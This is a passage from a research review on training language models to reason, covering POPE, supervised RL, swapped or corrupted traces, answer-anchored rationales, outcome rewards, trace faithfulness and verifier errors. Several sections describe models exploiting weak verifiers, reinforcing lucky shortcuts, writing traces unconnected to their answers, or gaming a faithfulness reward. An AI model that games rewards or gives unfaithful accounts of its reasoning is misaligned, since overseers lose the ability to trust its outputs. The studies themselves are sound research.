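A developer can also use an expert's solution without training the model to reproduce any of it. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems that are too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. In a common form of RLVR, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training adjusts it according to how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its reward is 0.875 above the average and the others are 0.125 below. If all eight fail, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

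Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) gives the model the beginning of a human solution and tells it to continue. Qu and colleagues choose the shortest beginning from which the model solves the problem at least once. If none works, they use a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts contain such a beginning, and half contain only the problem. The model earns rewards for its own continuations and never trains to reproduce the human text.

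They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt.

| Training | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on human beginnings with the model's own endings | 5.1% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
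| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |

After fine-tuning on the full human solutions, the model solved only 2.0% of the problems it had trained on and got worse on both competitions. Qu and colleagues describe two ways this training can fail. With many passes over the data, the model memorises the solutions, and its attempts become too similar for later reinforcement learning to explore. With few passes, it can't reliably write in either its own style or the experts'.

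Qu and colleagues think that practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them because the model first learns to finish a solution from a promising position, and then only has to find its own way to a similar position. Reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so attempts with a hint also pass through positions that the model could reach alone. To test this explanation, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

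*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole solution, one step at a time. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, writes private reasoning, and then proposes the next step. Its reward is 2M/T, where M is the length of the text that matches the expert's step and T is the combined length of the two steps. The private reasoning isn't scored, so the model can reach each step in its own way. In the mathematics experiment, DeepSeek-R1 rather than a human expert wrote the solutions to about 1,000 hard problems.

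The reward measures how closely the model's wording matches the expert's. If the expert's step is "ends in 9" and the model writes "ends in 1", eight of the nine characters match and the reward is 0.89, even though the step is wrong. A correct step that uses a different method could earn much less.

On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 24.6% before training, 16.3% after fine-tuning on R1's final solutions and 24.5% after RLVR. Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6% for their method, although the scores in their table average 26.9%. The lower figure is barely above the 26.6% for R³, an older method that starts the model near the end of the expert's solution, gradually moves the starting point back, and rewards only the final answer. Running RLVR after their method gave 28.3%. In a separate test on software repairs, a model trained with their method fixed 14.8%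 of problems when told which files to edit, compared with 8.4% for a model fine-tuned on examples of repairs.

### Which explanation fits the results

Small datasets can't fully explain the failures. Du and colleagues got large gains from only 20 QwQ traces, and the human solutions covered the same problems and were similar in length. A small dataset may still make other weaknesses worse, such as differences between authors.

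Uneven style can't explain all of the failures either, because fine-tuning on R1's final solutions, which came from a single model in a fixed format, still lowered accuracy by about eight points. But uneven style may have contributed to the poor results with human solutions. Training on 50 solutions by one person could test this, as could mixing traces from several reasoning models to see whether they become less useful.

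The absence of search in human solutions doesn't fully explain these results. Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on R1's complete traces, which include its exploration, and the average fell to 16.6%. Du and colleagues found that QwQ traces didn't help the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of their base model. Whether a model can learn from recorded search seems to depend on the model as well as the text. Comparing human solutions with QwQ traces doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the two also differ in wording, consistency and choice of method.

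The effects of skipped steps and unfamiliar style are harder to separate, since DAIL's expansion fills in steps and puts them in the model's own words at the same time. STaR's failure on the same problems shows that familiar wording isn't enough without the expert's ideas. The volunteers' solutions were far more detailed than a textbook's and still worked badly, so extra detail alone isn't enough either. In a better test, people would add the missing steps in their own style, and a model would separately rephrase the original solutions without adding steps.

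Human solutions also differ from model-written ones in their methods. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of solution for 4,895 problems. People relied more on symmetry and extra constructions, while models relied more on algebra and coordinates, with the largest differences in geometry. Liang and colleagues also gave two small models a single strategy as a hint. Case analysis often worked better when it came from a model's solution, and prime factorisation often worked better when it came from a person's. Fine-tuning on human solutions might therefore push a model towards methods it can't carry out, but this is a guess, because they tested hints and not training.

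The results for POPE suggest that human text contains useful information even when it is a poor training target. The second fine-tuning run in the table used the same beginnings of human solutions as POPE and scored 5.1% on the hard problems, while POPE scored 15.5%. However, the training methods also differ, because under POPE the model makes new attempts throughout training and learns from its failures as well as its successes.

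None of these experiments isolates the effect of how an answer was reached. The human solutions and the QwQ traces differ in that respect, but also in nearly everything else. DAIL's teacher had access to the expert's solution throughout, much like the writer of text D, and its traces still made good training data with the right loss.

A more direct test would record experts as they solve problems, have them write up their solutions afterwards, and train one model on the transcripts and another on the write-ups. Because training depends only on the texts, even this experiment would measure only how much of the search for a solution people leave out or change in the write-ups, and how much that impairs the model's learning.

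## Training on steps that are wrong, unrelated or written with the answer in view

Unlike the comparisons of human solutions with model traces, some experiments train separate models on the same problems and answers, changing only the steps. If models learn to solve problems by learning the steps, those trained on wrong steps should do worse.

### Steps from a different maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A program solved each maze with A*, a standard search algorithm, and logged every operation. A* keeps a list of cells it could visit next and picks the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the log entry "create 1 4 c1 c2" records the addition of cell (1, 4) to the list,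 one move from the start and at least two from the goal. A second program can replay the log and reject it if a step enters a wall or visits a cell that was never on the list, or if the final path differs from the one the search found.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its search log and a correct path. For a second dataset they shuffled the logs, so each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze but kept its own correct path. They did this for loop-free mazes, which have only one route between any two cells, and for grids with randomly placed walls. The table gives results on new mazes of the same kind, before and after RLVR. A log counts as valid if it passes the replay.

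| Mazes | Logs in training | Correct paths | Valid logs among correct paths | Correct paths after RLVR | Valid logs after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

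On loop-free mazes, the swapped logs worked about as well as the correct ones and far better than no logs. On mazes with random walls, the swapped logs worked much better than the correct ones. A second pair of models with different starting weights showed the same ranking (86.8% with swapped logs and 64.9% with correct ones).

The swapped model's fine-tuning logs are unrelated to the maze it is given, so it lowers its loss by writing a typical log whatever the maze. That log doesn't help predict the path, so the model has to learn to find the path from the maze itself. Any benefit from the logs must come from something other than their content. The extra tokens might give the model more rounds of computation before it answers, or training on logs might teach it general facts about grids, such as which cells are next to each other. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

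Part of the swapped model's lead on random walls may come from the difficulty of writing a long, correct log, rather than from any advantage of an unrelated one. Across five kinds of test maze, 31% of the logs from the model trained on correct random-wall logs were malformed, compared with 4% for the swapped model. Models often kept writing until they hit the length limit without producing a valid path.

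RLVR raised accuracy in every case but had no consistent effect on validity, which rose slightly for loop-free mazes and fell by almost half for random walls. The reward depends only on the path, not on whether the log is valid. In a smaller experiment with three-quarters of the training logs swapped, RLVR raised accuracy from 60.0% to 91.2%, while the share of valid logs among correct answers fell from 30.3% to 13.2%.

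The evidence for training on swapped steps is much weaker in a model that has already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on loop-free mazes, with logs written as English sentences. On new mazes of the same kind, it scored 99.7% after training on answers alone, 98.0% with swapped logs and 100% with correct ones. On loop-free mazes with longer corridors, the scores were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%. Across five kinds of maze, swapped logs did worse than answers alone on four, and correct logs did best on four. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their others, because the model trained on swapped logs still far outperformed the model before fine-tuning. But the model trained on answers alone did too. Swapped logs gave a large benefit only where training on answers alone had failed.

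### Steps from a different word problem

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. The solution takes five operations, which give 18 ilea per manatee, 21 manatees, 21 glands per manatee, 39 organs per manatee, and finally the product for the whole marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 is kept), so 39 becomes 16 and the answer is 14. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check the inputs as well as the arithmetic.

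Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. They swapped solutions between problems, and also scrambled the words and symbols in the first sentences of some solutions, leaving the rest intact.

| Steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
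| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, even though its steps were nonsense. For example, when asked about lizards in a newt house, it defined the ingredients of canned peas and then gave the right number of animals. On problems with 20 or more operations, it did little better than a model that always answered 0, which would score about 15% because zeros are common and any product with a zero is zero. Its scores were slightly lower than those of the model trained without any steps, whereas correct steps raised accuracy on 20-operation problems from 18% to 83%.

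Scrambling the first 10% of sentences made no clear difference to accuracy, though none of the resulting traces passed the checker. The traces still contained most of the useful work, since the scrambled part kept the right names and numbers and the sentences after it contained the rest of the calculation.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Even the model trained only on correct steps wrote invalid ones when problems were longer than those it had trained on. Of its correct answers, 0.5% contained invalid steps at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Valmeekam and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model trained on correct logs. On mazes that needed longer searches, its accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%, and the share of its correct answers with valid logs fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

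Of the 750 invalid solutions to word problems with 23 operations, 384 passed every check on format and arithmetic, and only a comparison with the problem revealed the mistake. In 377 of them, a step used the wrong quantity. The final answer was usually still correct by coincidence. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity or its result had the same value as the right one, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. The chance of guessing correctly is high because there are only 23 possible values and many zeros. With ordinary arithmetic, many of these answers would probably have been wrong.

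Other features of a solution can also suggest more understanding than the model has. In an earlier study of iGSM, models computed only the quantities the question needed, and the researchers took this as evidence of planning. But the training solutions also left out unneeded quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem, it computed nearly every quantity in new problems too. They also gave the original model familiar problems but asked for an intermediate quantity. At 20 operations, the share of its correct solutions with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and across the re-asked problems at least 89% of the unneeded steps led towards the answer to the original question. The increase is small, but it suggests that the model's ability to avoid unneeded steps depends partly on how the generator constructs its questions.

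### When the content of the steps matters

Unrelated steps helped with the mazes but not with the word problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, while the harder word problems needed longer chains of dependent calculations. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can do before it writes the next token. For a longer chain, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and that works only if the results belong to the right problem. The swapped model's scores fit this explanation, falling steadily from nearly 100% at four operations to 30% at eleven. Puduppully and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models wrote meaningless filler tokens instead of a trace. The filler worked almost as well as a trace on a task that splits into parallel parts, but it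 didn't seem to replace steps that build on each other.

The form of the answer may matter too. The model writes a maze path as a long list of moves, one at a time, so it can do some of the work while answering, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number. Testing the swapped maze model on longer searches would help settle this, but Valmeekam and colleagues report that test only for a model trained on correct logs.

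On this account, wrong steps should do little harm when a question needs only a short chain. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned two small models to answer questions about short texts. Each trace named the type of question and the relevant fact. In one example, the question is where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University, and the relevant fact is that he was at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, they used a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. One model trained on these traces cited the man's job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered that he worked at the museum.

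Incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. These results fit the explanation, because looking up a fact takes few dependent steps. In a related experiment with larger models, traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the best accuracy, but readers rated them harder to interpret than shorter traces.

A trace with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of sound steps, unlike a swapped trace, which gives a right answer after irrelevant steps. *Shape of Thought* reports that wrong-answer traces from stronger models can be better training data than correct solutions written by people. Du and colleagues similarly found that QwQ traces with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

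### Reinforcement learning after corrupted fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before RLVR, which might undo the damage from bad solutions. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this with a one-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They identified six common kinds of error in a model's own failed attempts, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then put one of these errors into the first or last equation of a correct solution and carried the result through to the final answer. For example, if a solution should compute 12 × 3 / 2 = 18, changing the division to multiplication gives 72.

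They also varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% and whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. This made 361 versions, including an uncorrupted one for comparison. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

After fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.6% with the uncorrupted data and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Accuracy fell most when correct steps led to wrong answers and least when wrong steps led to correct answers. RLVR on the original problems then raised the average to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst version was 43.6 percentage points behind the uncorrupted one before RLVR, but the largest gap afterwards was 1.8 points. A model's accuracy after fine-tuning was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy after RLVR.

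Misra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it scored 69.3%. It scored 60.7% when fine-tuned on the full set of correct GSM8K solutions before RLVR, and 35.0% with RLVR alone. The researchers conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and finds the method through reinforcement learning.

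Some of these differences are weaker evidence than they look. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums would teach more than right ones, so an eight-point difference may be mostly chance. The scoring accepted answers only in an exact format, so bad formatting may account for part of the low score of the model without fine-tuning. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1%, and the other starting points improved on that by less than ten points. Because the model could already reach most of the right answers, the experiment doesn't show that RLVR would repair bad training on problems the model can't yet solve.

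The word "unlearns" in the title also overstates the results. Misra and colleagues scored only final answers after RLVR, so the steps could still have been wrong. In the mazes with random walls, the same kind of training raised accuracy but made the logs less valid.

### Steps written from the answer

Steps can also be relevant to the problem and lead to the right answer, but be written by a writer who already had it. STaR trained a model partly on such steps in 2022, and others have since used the same idea to produce steps for the many questions that come with answers but no working. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how having the answer first affects the steps and the models trained on them.

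Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the written steps. The model that writes the training data sees both Q and A, so it draws its steps from P(R | Q, A). The student will have only the question, so it needs to draw from P(R | Q). By Bayes' rule, the two are related by

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q).

If the writer followed this rule exactly, showing it the answer would be equivalent to having it make many attempts without the answer and keeping those that reached A. Some of the solutions might be lucky guesses, but the writer could have produced all of them without help. But a prompt that includes the answer can lead a model to write text that goes straight to the known result. Peng and colleagues argue that students trained on such text learn a confident style without exploration, which fails when they don't know the answer in advance.

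### Measuring dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues propose three measures of how much the steps depend on the answer, which they call anchoring. Lexical anchoring measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the steps:

lexical = Σ idf(w) · min(n_R(w), n_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_A(w).

The sums run over content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question. The counts n_R(w) and n_A(w) are how often w occurs in the steps and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight.

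Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps a model predict each next token of the steps. For steps with T tokens,

trajectory = (1/T) · Σ [H(next token | Q, earlier steps) − H(next token | Q, A, earlier steps)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model reaches the sentence about the remainder in text B but can't divide by 4. It considers four remainders equally likely, which is an entropy of 2 bits. If it also sees that the answer is 9, only the remainder 2 fits, so the entropy drops to 0 and this token contributes 2 bits. A model that can divide has almost no uncertainty either way, and for it the same token contributes almost nothing.

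Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the finished steps help to predict the answer:

probabilistic = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If it rises from −2 without the steps to −0.5 with them, the score is 0.75.

All three scores require the answer as well as the steps, and the last two also require a particular model's probabilities, so the same text can score differently with different models. Even with this information, texts B and D would get identical scores. A high score doesn't prove rationalisation, because any good solution to the last-digit problem makes the answer 9 easy to predict, so its probabilistic anchoring should be close to 1. Peng and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by using chat questions with long answers, where the steps can prepare the answer without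 containing it. The measures are best suited to comparing large sets of texts, and only probes and similar tests can examine a model's internals for an answer fixed in advance.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

The obvious remedy is to tell the writer not to use or reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with two such instructions, one stronger than the other. They also tested their own method, in which the model sees the answer throughout but first writes an outline of labelled steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", without specific results. It then writes the full steps from the outline. In another version, a model fine-tuned to write this way produces the steps.

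The table shows anchoring scores, rescaled so that the low end is the score for steps written without the answer and the high end is the score for the answer itself used as steps. The last three columns give Qwen3-8B's scores after fine-tuning on each kind of step. ArenaHard tests open-ended questions, and MultiChallenge tests longer conversations.

| How the steps were written | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
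|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Told more strongly | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned writer | – | – | – | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The instructions slightly reduced how much of the answer's wording appeared, but made the choice of each token depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, and compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. They didn't test this mechanism directly, and the evidence that the instructions backfire isn't entirely consistent. An earlier version of the middle measure, recalibrated against steps written without the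 answer, gave 10.9 for the neutral prompt, 10.7 for the plain instruction and 11.5 for the stronger one.

Two language models also judged 500 examples of each kind. When they saw only the question and the steps, both rated the outline-first solutions as more self-contained than the neutral ones. When they also saw the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the steps written under the plain instruction as slightly more answer-driven than the neutral ones, but GPT-5.4 rated them as slightly less so.

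### What the students learned

Students trained on outline-first steps did better on all three tests in the table, while the instructions to hide the answer helped a little on ArenaHard and hurt on MultiChallenge. These results fit the anchoring scores, but the link is indirect because Peng and colleagues measured steps written by a model with 4 billion parameters, whereas a model with 235 billion wrote the students' training data.

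The AIME results are the most alarming. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% before this training. Training on the neutral steps cut that score by more than half, and even the best version left it far below 70.0%. Peng and colleagues take this to suggest that steps written from the answer can teach harmful habits. But they also say that the training data lacked competition-level mathematics, and fine-tuning on other material could have weakened the model's mathematics whether or not the writer had seen the answer.

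A smaller comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing the answer. On 16,000 questions, Peng and colleagues also trained on steps that a strong model wrote without seeing the answer. This gave an ArenaHard score of 45.2, against 44.0 for the neutral prompt with the answer visible. With a different strong model, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the answer therefore lowered the score by 1.2 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second. They report no such comparison for AIME. Training on the outline-first steps gave 48.2 and 39.6, higher than training on steps written without the answer, even though the model writing the outline-first steps could see the answer throughout.

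## Whether rewarding only the final answer favours reasoning over guessing

RLVR rewards right answers without checking the steps, but it should still make sound steps more common if they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do.

### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this idea into a theorem about GRPO, a common form of RLVR that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If a right answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an attempt's advantage is

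A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

Let s be the share of attempts with sound steps, α the probability that a sound attempt ends in the right answer, and β the guess rate. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. It also assumes that the group is large enough for stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers. Then

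average advantage of sound attempts = (1 − s)(α − β) / σ,

average advantage of unsound attempts = −s(α − β) / σ.

Sound attempts therefore gain on average and unsound ones lose. In the earlier example, 30% of attempts are sound, sound attempts succeed 90% of the time, and the guess rate is 20%. The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and σ is the square root of 0.41 × 0.59, or 0.49. The average advantage is +1.00 for sound attempts and −0.43 for unsound ones, though the advantages of individual attempts differ from these averages.

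| Attempt | Share of all attempts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, right answer | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound steps, wrong answer after a slip | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound steps, right answer | 14% | +1.20 |
| Unsound steps, wrong answer | 56% | −0.83 |

Training reinforces a lucky guess exactly as strongly as a derived answer. Unsound reasoning becomes rarer only because it fails more often.

The averages can also hide an unsound method that often gets the right answer. Suppose that, of every 70 unsound attempts, 60 are blind guesses that succeed 10% of the time and 10 use a shortcut that succeeds 80% of the time. The overall guess rate is still 20%, so none of the figures above change. But the shortcut's average advantage is (0.80 − 0.41)/0.49, or +0.79, so training makes it more common. Its advantage turns negative only when the mean reward passes 80%. If the shortcut succeeds more often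 than careful derivation, as recall of leaked answers might, training favours it throughout. Wen and colleagues accept that pretraining can leave a model with biases that happen to produce right answers, and that RLVR may reinforce them.

### Whether the steps improve in practice

A model trained with RLVR usually beats its base model (the model before RLVR) on a single attempt, but the base model often catches up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already find. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's extra successes are lucky guesses. This is plausible for AIME, where 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

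They therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR. By this stricter measure, the RLVR-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. The base model could not have seen the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training cutoff. The difference was small on two easier sets, and the RLVR-trained model did no better on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

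Wen and colleagues also repeated the training run. The share of right answers that had sound steps rose from the start, on easy and hard training questions alike. After 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easy questions were right, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still had flawed reasoning. The theorem's second assumption helps to explain why. If every attempt at a problem gets the right answer, all the rewards are equal, so training does not favour the sound solutions.

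The comparison depends on the judge, because one mistaken approval in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. The trained model still led when a solution counted as correct only if every verdict on it was positive, so occasional mistakes probably don't explain its lead. A judge biased towards the style of RLVR-trained models could, however, exaggerate it.

Other studies found less improvement. In *FAPO* (2025), the proportion of flawed solutions with right answers stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. Such solutions seemed to help early in training and hold the model back later, and penalising them improved the final results. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), RLVR raised accuracy on questions that include images, but the proportion of answers that were both right and consistent with the reasoning didn't change, so the gains came from right answers that the reasoning didn't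 support. In one such case from *ContextRL* (2026), a model compares two pairs of magnets and says that one pair attracts because a north pole faces a south pole. The picture shows two south poles, which repel, but the model still picks the right option and would earn the full reward.

### Answers that do not depend on the trace

Sound steps can't raise the chance of a right answer if the model doesn't use them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how far answers depend on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token k, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability pₖ of its original answer. For a trace of T tokens, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

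CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. In bits, it runs from 0 to 1. If the answer's probability is 0.1 in the first half of a trace and 0.9 in the second, the divergence is 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the probability is 0.9 from the beginning, CIR is 0, and the trace made no difference to the answer.

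Their other measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). GPT-4o-mini reads the trace with the answer removed and predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if the predictions agree and 0 otherwise. Neither measure tests soundness, since a trace that leads clearly to a wrong answer can score well on both.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic problems. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the trained model tended to write out slopes and intersections, and both scores rose. On problems that ask for a series of changes to a matrix, such as mirroring and cropping, accuracy could improve even as the traces shrank to vague plans.

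The control was the same model trained to answer without any trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, answering directly was on average 5 points more accurate than answering with a trace. Where either score was high, answering with a trace was 18 points more accurate.

A model with a low CIR may still have computed the answer internally rather than guessed it, perhaps while writing the answer out, as the maze models in the previous section may have done. But it didn't reach the answer through the written steps, so the theorem doesn't show that rewarding the answer favours sound steps. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, sound and unsound traces end in the right answer equally often, so α equals β and both average advantages are 0.

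This helps reconcile the two studies. Competition problems need long chains of dependent steps, so a large model gains from writing those steps correctly. A small model, however, can learn many of the puzzles without writing anything useful.

Yu and colleagues improved the traces in two experiments. In one, on eight tasks with scores near 0, they fine-tuned the model before RLVR on traces by o3-mini, with the final answers left out. With 64 of these examples, CIR after RLVR was about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without them. Accuracy also rose. In the other experiment, they added CIR or SR to the reward, which generally raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. A model could in principle raise its CIR just by delaying any sign of its answer, so developers who reward CIR would need other checks.

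### What the training record can reveal

The rewards, probabilities and gradients that training already produces may not be enough for a developer to find the unsound solutions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that they are not enough in a related case, where the verifier (the program that gives the rewards) accepts some incorrect responses.

The proof compares a case where every accepted response is correct with one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record. An alarm based on that record would go off equally often whether or not there were errors. By similar reasoning, no method is guaranteed to identify which accepted responses are wrong, even if the developer knows that some are. No method is guaranteed to reduce the errors without also reducing correct responses either,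 because the record would be the same if the correct responses were wrong and the wrong ones correct.

In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers used the true labels of a quarter of the accepted responses to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

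The proof is about verifier errors, and accepting a lucky guess isn't an error if the verifier checks only the final answer. The proof still applies if "correct" means that a response has both a right answer and sound steps. Accepting Text C, which uses a false rule about exponents ending in 6, is then an error, and we can't tell from the rewards alone how many such solutions there are.

But the record also contains the solutions. The proof allows any set of labels that fits the verifier's decisions, including one in which text C is labelled sound, but a reader can rule that set out with some arithmetic. The reader then adds information the verifier lacks, which Moya and colleagues say a remedy must do. So the proof doesn't rule out checking the steps as a remedy. Checking them still wouldn't help with provenance, because texts B and D would get the same label.

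Moya and colleagues also study when errors become a larger share of the accepted responses. Accepted responses earn the same reward whether or not they are correct, so the result depends on which kind is more common and on how training on one affects the other. In a simulation where 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, training made correct responses more common. When 30% were wrong at the start, correct responses became more common at first and then rarer, and when 50% were wrong, they became rarer throughout training.

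Wen and colleagues' theorem is more optimistic because the unsound attempts it covers often give wrong answers, while these errors never do. Outcome rewards can discourage a bad method only when it gives wrong answers, so they discourage the rule in text C only if the training problems include exponents such as 2016.

### When training generalises and when it memorises

Whether rewarding only the final answer favours reasoning also depends on the model's starting point. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on very few problems, with wrong answer keys, or with no key at all. With eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to get within 1% of its highest training reward, by which time it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of new problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained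 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues interpret the fast rise in Llama's training reward as memorisation.

Their experiment with wrong answer keys supports this. They replaced some right answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. On maths, Llama's training reward hardly changed however many answers were wrong, so Llama learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Its results on new problems got worse once half the key was wrong. The Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the key wrong.

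Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the memorisation. Rahman and colleagues point instead to reasoning faithfulness, by which they mean that the steps justify the answer and are consistent with it. This concerns whether the reasoning is sound more than whether the model used it to reach the answer. A language model judged the solutions for faithfulness, and on maths far fewer of Llama's right answers passed than of Qwen's.

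The other subjects give weaker support. Nearly all models scored high on science, and Qwen and Llama scored about the same on graph problems. The models that generalised best stood out only when the researchers measured how varied the justified solutions were. With two model families and three subjects, it is hard to know whether this measure would predict the results of other models.

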